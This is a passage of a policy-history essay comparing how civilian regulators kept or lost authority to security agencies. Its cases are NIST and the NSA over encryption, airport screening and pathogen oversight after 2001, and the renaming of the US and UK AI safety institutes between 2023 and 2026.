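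Reagan signed the bill on January 8, 1988. U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) made the bureau responsible for standards to protect sensitive, unclassified information in federal computers. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's guidelines only where the bureau itself decided that they suited this purpose. The president could overrule a standard but could not delegate that power. A president who overruled one had to tell two congressional committees promptly and publish the decision.

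This was much more accountable than NSDD-145, but the law covered only the government's own computers. It did not change export controls, which gave the NSA a great deal of influence over private companies.

### The 1989 memorandum

In March 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the law. Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, signed for the agency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989). Two years earlier he had told Congress that the bill would remove the potential for conflict between the two agencies.

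The memorandum set up a working group with three members from each agency. The group would review planned security techniques before the public saw them, to make sure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of commerce and defense, and it could then go through the National Security Council to the president. Nobody could act on the matter until the dispute was resolved. NIST also agreed to ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic methods.

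GAO objected within weeks. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) warned that the president could now block a standard before NIST had issued it, without notifying Congress. NIST thought the group would review only research projects, but Socolar said the NSA could still hold up research that NIST wanted to do.

The NSA had a serious reason for wanting to see NIST's work early. Clinton Brooks argued that if it waited until NIST proposed a standard, the technology would already be public, and a president who overruled the standard could not make the technology secret again. *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, accepted that the agencies were happy with the arrangement but doubted that Congress had intended it. Nobody had ever used the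 appeal procedure in the act, and officials at both agencies took this as a sign that the relationship worked well. It may only show that the working group settled disputes before they reached an appeal.

### Why NIST gave way

NIST could not do the work alone. In fiscal year 1988 it had $1 million and 17 staff for computer security. The appropriation rose to $2.7 million the next year and the staff roughly doubled, but from 1990 other agencies, mainly in the Defense Department, supplied 30 to 40 percent of the money. A NIST representative told GAO that the agency lacked the resources to develop and evaluate encryption methods without help. NIST discussed these methods with the NSA mostly in classified meetings, so outside cryptographers could not easily provide that help.

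In 1987 testimony, Kammer warned Congress that the NSA had technical skills the bureau was unlikely ever to acquire. CAISI's $10 million a year is more than NIST had then, but CAISI has no statute like the 1987 act. The NSA also decides which AI models the government should see early.

Sometimes the NSA got its way just by refusing to help. In 1989 NIST wanted to write a standard for generating DES keys that attackers could not guess. According to a NIST memo, the NSA worried that the standard would improve the private sector's security. The NSA withheld its help, and NIST dropped the project.

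The two agencies also disagreed about digital signatures, which let someone check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST's members of the working group preferred RSA, a well-known method that could also encrypt messages. By July 1990 the group had met 18 times in 13 months without agreeing on a public method, according to memos in EPIC's *New NIST NSA Revelations*. In 1991 NIST proposed a method designed by the NSA that could sign messages but not encrypt them. RSA's patent gave NIST another reason to avoid it, but GAO attributes the missing encryption function to concerns at the NSA and the FBI.

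The Commerce Department made this method mandatory for federal agencies in 1994. The NSA had shaped this civilian standard, but neither it nor NIST could make the market adopt it, and software companies mostly kept using RSA. In Route Fifty's *Administration to relax digital signature policy* (1997), a NIST specialist admitted that too few commercial products supported the government's method, and NIST was considering adding other methods.

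### The Clipper chip

In 1990 the NSA proposed a technique for encrypting communications that left the government a way to read them. NIST rejected it because NIST wanted methods that were public and could run as software. In April 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered NIST to write a standard for the technique, using an NSA-designed chip called Clipper. The 1987 act had given NIST some protection from the NSA, but a president who agreed with the NSA could still overrule NIST.

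Each Clipper chip had its own key, which the government split in two. NIST kept one half and an office in the Treasury kept the other. Officials with legal authority to tap a telephone could get both halves and decode the call. The encryption method was classified. Nobody had to use Clipper. NIST estimated that the system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

Industry disliked the secrecy, and many people did not trust the government with the keys. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, complained to Congress that a Defense Department agency effectively controlled a Commerce Department standard. In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the part that let officials decrypt their communications. The next month Vice President Al Gore promised to explore alternatives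 for computer networks, including unclassified methods that ran as software, but kept Clipper for telephones. Few people outside the government bought the telephones, and the project faded.

### Encryption exports

The government classed most strong encryption software as munitions, so companies needed a State Department license to export it. The NSA reviewed the products under mostly classified criteria. In 1992 the State Department proposed moving mass-market software to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, because such software was already too widely available to control. The NSA successfully opposed the move.

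Companies did get faster reviews for some products, but two of the permitted encryption methods were limited to keys of 40 bits. DES used 56-bit keys, so an attacker had 65,536 times as many possible keys to try. GAO described a German company that could not buy a fast encryption chip from American manufacturers and had a Japanese company make it instead. The Software Publishers Association estimated that American companies' potential share of the foreign market for such software would be worth $3 billion to $6 billion a year by 1997. The association was an interested party, and GAO thought the sales actually lost were impossible to measure.

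In November 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control. Even under a civilian agency, companies still needed licenses to export many strong products, and the Justice Department joined the reviews. Exporters got easier terms for 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the government recover keys. The government lifted most restrictions on retail products only in January 2000.

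The courts had added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the export rules were unconstitutional. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they decided it.

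### Who defeated stronger control

Published research was probably the main reason the government failed to control encryption. American academics had published the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the 1970s, and by 1993 industry groups could cite about 16 companies in six foreign countries that sold encryption products. Export controls could not make that knowledge secret again, which supports Leicht's view that encryption was too hard to contain. Lost sales then gave large American companies a reason to lobby against the controls. Court rulings also helped, but they came late and never settled the legal question.

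NIST played a small part in resisting the NSA. In 1988 it renewed DES for general use, although the NSA had wanted to limit it to electronic payments. It also rejected the idea behind Clipper until the president overruled it. The advisory board created by the 1987 act was bolder. In December 1991 it told NIST's director that the signature standard had serious problems, and in 1992 it called for a national review of cryptography before the government approved the standard. But NIST, a civilian agency, also helped run the NSA's Clipper project by writing its standard and storing half of the keys.

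The act did keep formal authority in civilian hands. A new presidential directive replaced most of NSDD-145 in 1990. EPIC reports that a board Clinton created in 1994 recommended putting the NSA in charge of all government computer security, but NIST kept its role. Because the law specified who was supposed to decide, GAO and OTA could also show Congress how far the agencies had departed from it.

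NIST was much more independent when it replaced DES. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from any country to submit designs, and it let other experts attack them in public. It chose a Belgian design in 2000.

### The random-number standard

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating them, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed constants, and anyone who knew a secret mathematical relationship between them could use a small sample of its output to predict the rest.

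Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but NIST left the method in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers used documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it withdrew its recommendation of the method. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept the secret relationship, but the NSA had supplied the constants without showing how it chose them.

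This is a version of the ready-made tool objection. The NSA's role in approving standards was public under NSDD-145, but Dual_EC_DRBG carried NIST's name, which gave companies more reason to trust it.

NIST asked a group of outside experts to review its work on cryptography. In July 2014 the experts recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers. They said NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. NIST had been legally free to reject that advice since 1988.

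## Airport screening and dangerous pathogens after September 2001

On September 11, 2001, hijackers seized four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. Over the following weeks, letters containing anthrax killed five more and infected another 17. Civilian agencies already regulated airport screening and the laboratory trade in dangerous pathogens. By the end of 2002, Congress had moved screening from its regulator to a new security department, but had left pathogens with their existing regulator and given that regulator new powers.

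Airport screening and dangerous pathogens make a better comparison than the wartime takeovers because the same Congress dealt with both at about the same time. But neither field went to the military or an intelligence agency, so they mainly show when a crisis leads to a civilian regulator losing its responsibilities.

### Screening under the airlines

Airlines had been responsible for screening passengers since 1972, and most hired security companies to do it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checked the screeners by sending agents through with dangerous objects. Two weeks after the attacks, Dillingham (2001) told senators in *Aviation Security*, testimony for GAO, that screeners had missed 13% of these objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. Results in the 1990s were worse, but the government had made the figures secret.

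Few screeners stayed long enough to become good at the job. At the 19 largest airports, annual turnover averaged 126% in the year to April 1999, and one airport reported 416%. In a separate count, 142 of the 993 screeners trained at one airport over about a year still worked there at the end. Many screening companies paid a starting wage of $6 an hour or less, and fast-food restaurants in the same airports often paid more.

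The FAA had known about the turnover among screeners since at least 1979. In 1996 Congress told it to certify screening companies, which would have let it hold them to standards of training and performance. Five years later the FAA still had not issued the rule, and was about two and a half years past its own target date. This partly supports the premise that civilian oversight takes years to build, although the FAA also used the years it had poorly.

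### Congress takes over the checkpoints

On October 11, 2001, the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make screeners federal employees under the attorney general. President George W. Bush and the Republican leaders of the House preferred contractors under federal supervision, and the House sided with them, 218 to 214, according to Police Magazine.

The compromise that Bush signed on November 19 made screeners federal employees, as the Senate wanted, and placed them in the Transportation Department, as the House wanted. A new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) would run screening, and airports could ask to go back to contractors after three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* notes that the TSA's head could issue security rules at once, without public comment or a cost-benefit analysis, subject to review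 by an oversight board. Members of both houses had complained that earlier security laws were slow to take effect. But the FAA said its certification rule was late because it needed data on screeners' performance, and skipping public comment would not have supplied that data.

The FAA had estimated that a federal workforce would need 28,000 people. The TSA deployed more than 50,000, according to GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening*. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that weaknesses remained after the switch to a federal workforce.

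A year later, the Homeland Security Act moved the TSA into the new Department of Homeland Security. The hard political fight had been over whether the government should do the screening. Once it did, moving the screeners to a security department was part of a much larger reorganization.

### The pathogen register

Congress passed a law in 1996 to control transfers of dangerous biological agents between laboratories. From April 1997, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), registered laboratories that sent or received "select agents" such as anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories that held these agents without transferring them did not have to register. The program had money for only nine staff in 2001.

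The PATRIOT Act, the antiterrorism law of October 2001, barred certain people from working with dangerous pathogens and added criminal penalties. A June 2002 law required every laboratory that possessed these pathogens to register. It also set up a parallel program at the Agriculture Department for plant and animal diseases. The same law required security risk checks on laboratories and their staff by the attorney general, who gave the job to the FBI, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *History of FSAP* (2023). CDC staff expected their work to grow tenfold.

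That same month, the White House proposed the *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2002), which would have moved enforcement of the pathogen rules to the Department of Homeland Security, along with the NIST division that worked on computer security. HHS Secretary Tommy Thompson was willing to let the pathogen program go, saying in *HHS and the Department of Homeland Security* (2002) that the CDC "is a public health agency and not a regulatory body". GAO also agreed with the transfer, and Heinrich (2002) testified in *Homeland Security* that the program's mission fitted the new department.

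Congress left both with their civilian agencies anyway. The final act changed little in the pathogen law, as a note in the U.S. Code shows. HHS had set security requirements in consultation with the attorney general, and now had to set them in "collaboration" with the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security.

This is good evidence for the softening claim, since the security agencies got only a defined part of an existing civilian program. It also fits a mild version of the ready-made tool objection. The FBI could vet scientists systematically because they and their laboratories had to register with a civilian agency.

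### The effect on research

Regulation had annoyed some scientists before the attacks. In 1999 the CDC told Congress that regulating researchers had damaged some long-standing relationships, even though it had worked closely with them on the transfer rules, according to a statement on the HHS website.

By late October 2003, the agencies had completed only about half of their inspections under the expanded program, with full compliance due on November 12. Perkel reported in *'Select agent' clearances delayed* that the American Society for Microbiology wanted the deadline postponed because research on defenses against biological weapons might otherwise have to stop. According to *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman later worried that the rules might leave the country more vulnerable by hindering work on treatments and vaccines.

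The best evidence is mixed. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported that the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola, and of people writing them, had grown since 2002, but that each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in federal research money. The rules probably account for some of that increase, but a sudden surge in biodefense funding would also raise the cost per paper, because new laboratories take years to produce results.

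Civilian administration doesn't protect research from White House restrictions either. The health and agriculture departments still run the program, but in July 2026 the White House announced a policy for stopping "high-risk" life sciences research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the forbidden categories were so broad that the policy would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

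### Why the regulators fared differently

The FAA had a much worse reputation than the CDC. Auditors had been publishing the FAA's failures for years, and Congress was tired of them. The CDC's record as a regulator was not good either, but few people knew that. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2002) found "significant management weaknesses" in how the CDC registered laboratories and tracked shipments. GAO released the report on November 22, 2002, the day Congress finished work on the Homeland Security Act. HHS as a whole had earned good marks for its work on bioterrorism, according to Government Executive's *Public health officials nervous about plan to move HHS agencies* (2002). So reputation explains a good deal, if reputation means what legislators had heard about an agency and not how well it regulated.

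Technical knowledge only partly explains why the pathogen register stayed with HHS. Deciding which microbes to list takes expertise that a security department would have had to build from nothing, whereas American airport screeners needed only 12 hours of classroom training. But the White House bill would have left the scientific decisions with HHS, and Thompson offered to lend experts for the rest of the work. Health groups and members of Congress also warned against splitting up public health expertise. They were mostly talking about research and emergency preparedness, but their campaign may have protected the register too, by making Congress wary of taking anything from HHS.

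If public blame had decided the outcome, pathogen oversight might have fared worse than airport screening. Investigators suspected early on that the anthrax came from an American laboratory, possibly a federal one, while Dillingham told senators that nobody yet fully knew which weaknesses in aviation security had helped the hijackers. Still, everyone who flew had seen the screeners, and hardly anyone had heard of the CDC's register. Blame seems to explain the kind of remedy better than it explains who administered it. People feared a rogue scientist, so Congress had the FBI check scientists. Military management would not have been an obvious safeguard, since in 2008 federal prosecutors blamed the anthrax attacks on a researcher at an Army laboratory, who had died before they could charge him.

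Both outcomes were consistent with what the regulated groups wanted. Airlines had paid for screening for almost thirty years and had little reason to fight to keep it. Senator Ernest Hollings, who sponsored the Senate bill, called the final law "an airline stimulus bill", partly because it was meant to get people flying again (Government Executive, *Congress passes bill federalizing airport security*, 2001). Microbiologists wanted to stay under HHS. But they could not keep the FBI out, and the airlines' views on screening had not persuaded Congress to act before the attacks. The groups' preferences probably made a takeover of screening easier and a takeover of pathogen oversight harder, but did not decide either outcome.

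Two less dramatic differences may matter as much. First, the government could take over bag searches without taking over the airlines, but taking over the handling of anthrax would have meant running the laboratories. Second, Congress had assigned the expanded pathogen program to HHS in June 2002 and would have had to reverse itself within months to move it. Its committees also had their own reasons to protect the departments they oversaw. The House followed its Agriculture Committee's advice, moving 3,200 border inspectors to the new department but leaving the rest of the Agriculture Department's inspection service where it was (Rawson 2002, *Homeland Security Department*).

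An AI testing body resembles the CDC program in that it has specialized expertise, and the FAA in that it could easily be blamed for a failure. The outcome would also depend on which functions officials wanted to take over. A security agency could take over testing models before release without running an AI company, because testing, like searching bags, can be separated from the rest of the business.

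### Plans waiting for a disaster

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that big policy changes happen during short "windows of opportunity". Advocates work out their proposals long beforehand, often for other reasons. When a problem suddenly becomes urgent and the politics are favorable, they present a proposal as the solution. If they have nothing ready, the window may close before they can prepare a proposal.

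Thomas Birkland called the disasters that open these windows "focusing events". In *The World Changed Today*, Birkland (2004) cautions that even the September 11 attacks did not automatically produce new policy. The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, which many people first took for another bombing, had already led Congress to debate many of the aviation security measures it adopted in 2001.

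A federal takeover of screening was already under discussion before the attacks. GAO had asked airlines, airports and others about four arrangements, including a new federal agency inside the Transportation Department, which is close to what Congress later created. Most thought federal control would improve screening, but the sample was tiny. Only nine airlines and airports assessed the agency, and four assessed a government corporation. For pathogens, the obvious plan was to extend the existing register from laboratories that shipped agents to everyone who had them.

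This supports the premise that in a crisis officials use what they already have, but it complicates the advice to build a regulator early. People drafted a replacement for the FAA even though it already existed, and they used its own test results to help make their case. An early regulator gives officials an option in a crisis, but whether they expand or replace it depends a lot on how well it has worked.

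### Surveillance and online privacy

Leicht uses the PATRIOT Act as a warning about laws written after a shock. The act grew out of a bill that the Senate passed 96 to 1 on the same day as the first aviation bill. Among other things, the final act made it easier for law enforcement to monitor internet activity, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Public opinion was favorable. In a CBS/New York Times poll on September 13 and 14, quoted in Spiked's *Online insecurity* (2001), 74% of respondents said Americans would have to give up some personal freedoms to be safe from terrorism. A week later, 79% said so.

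Surveillance, however, already had laws. Congress had regulated wiretapping since 1968, and the PATRIOT Act loosened those rules. Congress can therefore weaken an established statute quickly if the public and nearly every senator want the change.

By contrast, no general federal law covered what companies could do with people's data online. Early in 2001 a law seemed possible. The Federal Trade Commission had concluded the year before that the country needed one, and eWeek reported that the American Electronics Association, which had 3,000 member companies, was urging Congress to act quickly. Tillman counted as many as 12 congressional hearings on internet privacy and electronic government in the months before the attacks. Afterward the hearings were about bioterrorism, critical infrastructure and homeland security. In October the commission's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too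 soon for legislation.

The attacks probably ended a campaign for a privacy law that was already in trouble. Months earlier, eWeek's *Privacy Momentum Slows on Capitol Hill* had reported that the Senate Commerce Committee had held no privacy hearings since the new Congress began, and that a letter from the House majority leader had slowed the bills there. Muris also favored free markets and might have opposed a law even without the attacks.

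Hollings tried again with a bill that would have let people see the personal information companies kept about them. The Commerce Committee, which he chaired, approved it in May 2002. By September it was stuck behind 13 spending bills, the coming elections and homeland security (Gaudin, 2002, *Online Privacy Bill Stalls In Senate*), and the Senate never voted on it. Congress did pass privacy rules for the government's own websites and information systems that autumn. An AI oversight bill still in committee when a disaster struck could easily stall the same way, even if nobody in the security agencies opposed it.

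## US and British AI policy, 2023 to 2025: from safety to security

In November 2023 the American and British governments each announced a civilian institute to test frontier models. Both institutes had "safety" in their names, and by June 2025 both governments had removed the word. Presidents and ministers made the change through orders, memoranda and press releases, without a vote in either legislature. Unlike the American changes of 2001 and 2002, it did not follow a disaster.

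| Date | Document | Who gained authority | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Commerce Department | The reporting thresholds, but not the companies' reports |
| October 2024 | Biden's national security memorandum | AI Safety Institute for unclassified tests, NSA and Energy Department for classified ones | The memorandum, but not its annex |
| November 2024 | Announcement of a testing group | AI Safety Institute, as chair | The group's members and subjects |
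| February 2025 | Renaming of the British institute | Nobody gained legal powers | The new priorities and, later, research reports |
| June 2025 | Statement creating CAISI | CAISI, working with defense and intelligence agencies | The new mandate and some evaluations |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | CAISI and the Defense Department | The plan |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission order | Energy Department | The order, while access to the computing platform depends on vetting |

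### A reporting duty under a wartime law

On October 30, 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies training very large models. Each company had to describe its training plans, report who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things (Federal Register, 2023). Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

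Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would take about 11.6 days to reach the general threshold for models. These thresholds were public, unlike the NSA's threshold of 2026. But the security agencies already had some influence, because Commerce had to consult the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence about the definitions.

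Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. He used a second emergency law, on international economic threats, for a planned rule that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Although the order was written in terms of risk, its legal authority came from laws for war production and emergencies.

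A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Biden had overreached by using the Defense Production Act to regulate AI. Earlier presidents had used the act to deal with shortages of physical goods, and the brief warned that extending it to AI set a bad precedent. But the act does let presidents gather information from industry, so a reporting requirement was one of the milder ways Biden could have used it. The act also dates from 1950, so Hegseth could have threatened Anthropic with it in 2026 even if Biden had never used it.

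Trump's repeal ended compulsory reporting less than fifteen months after Biden introduced it, before Commerce had finished the rule that would have put reporting on a regular schedule. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the order he repealed. The 2026 order did not restore compulsory reporting.

### Who tested what

The US AI Safety Institute relied on voluntary agreements. The agreements it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 included joint research on reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

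Two months later, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the institute the government's main contact for AI companies and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing. The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before release, if companies cooperated, for capabilities such as launching cyberattacks, speeding up work on biological weapons and carrying out malicious acts autonomously. Biden also wanted the testing to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate.

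Other agencies got the classified work. The NSA had 120 days to develop fast tests of models' cyberattack capabilities. The Energy Department would test for nuclear risks, partly with restricted data on atomic weapons. Both had to send their results to the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute had to report to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser, but did not have to publish anything.

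Under this arrangement, a civilian body was supposed to get unusually good access to what the security agencies were learning. But Biden had also told the NSA to develop its own expertise on frontier models and its own capability to test them, more than a year and a half before Trump's order of June 2026. This slightly weakens the objection that civilian regulation gives security agencies a ready-made tool, because the NSA did not need to take its testing capability from the civilian institute.

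In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute began chairing a taskforce of the agencies that test AI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce covered subjects ranging from biological security to "conventional military capabilities". It continued under the next president, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part. This civilian-led arrangement was better than the NIST–NSA working group of 1989, where the NSA had half the seats, but the chair could not make other agencies share classified information.

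### CAISI's new mandate

The institute's future looked doubtful after Trump returned to office. Its director left in February 2025, and the press reported that it might lose much of its staff. But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a new name and new priorities for it.

Lutnick complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", then promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory.

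CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's memorandum had also listed human rights and the autonomy of AI systems, but Lutnick mentioned neither. CAISI's new tasks were to compare American models with those of "adversaries", look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and guard against foreign regulation that Lutnick considered burdensome. It would develop tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and coordinate with the Commerce bureau that runs export controls.

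CAISI stayed inside NIST, its own evaluations stayed unclassified, and at first it kept publishing them. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less secure than American ones. It also measured how often the DeepSeek models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, so CAISI still evaluated political bias when the model was Chinese.

Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, put CAISI in the lead on testing frontier models for national-security risks. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. The plan also recommended that the Defense Department sign agreements giving it priority access to private computing power in a national emergency. Those agreements would come closer to preparing for a government takeover of AI than anything in CAISI's mandate, but they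 don't depend on CAISI.

### Talk of a Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act for supplies the program needed. The companies would presumably have stayed privately owned, as in the looser arrangement Aschenbrenner had forecast five months earlier. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

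In June and July 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military and administrative uses of their models. The sums were small for companies raising billions from investors. The contracts mattered more because each company now had to agree with the Pentagon on what its models could be used for. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over this in 2026.

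When Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, he compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, would combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific models and run AI agents on problems in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology. Trump's order did not make AGI the goal or put any AI company under government control. The mission is weak evidence that a government AGI project has begun, but it could give the department, which has long experience of secret work, more of the computing power and skills such a project would need.

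### Britain's institute

British security officials were involved from the beginning. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team whose first progress report (2023) names seven members of its advisory board. Three worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. In the report, the taskforce also thanks its director for his "'General Groves' energy", a reference to the head of the Manhattan Project.

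The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), gave it four subjects: dangerous uses, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Harm to society included biased outputs, discrimination and damage to privacy. The institute was "not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

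Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. He said its work "won't change", but the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would also assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ.

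Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department were dealing with bias. He added that the government could not ignore possible danger from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them. Britain therefore kept loss of control on the agenda more explicitly than Lutnick did that summer.

The research that followed was broader than the announcement suggested. The AI Security Institute still lists work on how AI could influence people's views and on how society can become more resilient as AI spreads. The institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, and by then its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's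 technology chief called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body on AI's progress. She was praising her own institute's work, but the NSA publishes nothing comparable about its tests.

### The British AI bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek legislation to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had published no such bill by the end of 2025. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in September 2025, but Congress did not pass their bill.

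The claim that civilian AI regulation prevents later national-security control went untested in the US and Britain during this period. Neither country had a binding national law on frontier models, or a civilian regulator with real powers that security agencies would have had to work around.

The British institute's lack of powers may have helped it get access to models. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. But an institute that relies on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

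When ministers did seek stronger powers, they used a cybersecurity bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), they proposed a clause in October 2026 that would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause was part of a wider push on AI threats, which the Cabinet Office announced jointly with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said that British law still lacked, among other things, statutory access to models and any power to stop a dangerous one. Britain may finally get an AI statute on security grounds, with the broad powers that security arguments tend to produce.

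### Captured or kept alive

These changes can be read as security interests capturing the two institutes. RUSI counts both renamings among the signs that governments are securitizing frontier AI. New leaders inherited trained staff, testing methods and relationships with companies, and redirected them with an announcement. This is roughly what the ready-made tool objection predicts, because the people who built the institutes could not choose who would direct them later.

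Elected governments repurposed both institutes by narrowing their mandates, and civilian departments rather than security agencies kept control of them. The security work predated this change, as GCHQ's place on the British advisory board and Biden's memorandum show.

On the other reading, the institutes survived because they were useful to security. Trump canceled the 2023 order, but his administration kept the institute and its tests for cyberattacks and weapons, and dropped the work on rights. CAISI's usefulness to security also won it some conservative support. Senator Budd, a Republican, cited the DeepSeek evaluation in a letter arguing that the ability to evaluate frontier AI would only become more critical, and sent a copy to the NSA's director (Budd, 2026). A body known mainly for studying discrimination would have struggled to get such support in Washington in 2025.

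This second reading explains the events of 2025 better, although nobody can know whether Trump would have closed an institute that had no security role. It modestly supports the softening claim, because having civilians who publish some of their findings is better than having none. But their position was fragile because no equivalent of the Computer Security Act gave auditors a standard for judging CAISI's conduct.

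### Bias, jobs and rights

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's work. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such harms could turn the public against AI. Because those harms had already happened, a focus on "demonstrable" risks would not by itself justify leaving them out.

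Trump's repeal of Biden's 2023 order also covered its sections on jobs, which had called for a study of AI's effects on the labor market and guidance for employers. CAISI's new mandate did not mention jobs either, although anger over layoffs is one source of the demands for nationalization.

A deeper objection concerns who decides how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) start from the view of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a danger and society, through its representatives, should decide whether the benefits are worth it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups have taken over that decision. They say that by invoking an arms race with China and speculative threats to human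 survival, these companies and groups have helped justify rapid military use of systems that would fail ordinary safety standards. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute sees the British partnership with the defense laboratory as part of the same turn toward military use.

Their account of nuclear safety is too favorable, given the complaints about the Atomic Energy Commission's radiation rules. Testing whether a model helps people build weapons is also different from approving it for use in war. But they are right that no legislature in either country had decided how dangerous a frontier model could be before someone had to stop its release. An institute that only measures the danger cannot set that limit.

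The best defense of the narrower mandates is that specialized bodies can divide the work. Tests for chemical or nuclear dangers need secrets that only governments hold, while universities and ordinary regulators can study bias. This division works only if someone keeps doing the work outside the narrower mandates. Kyle had assured Parliament that his department would handle bias, but MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that the government abolished the department in July 2026 and shared out its functions. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

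## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

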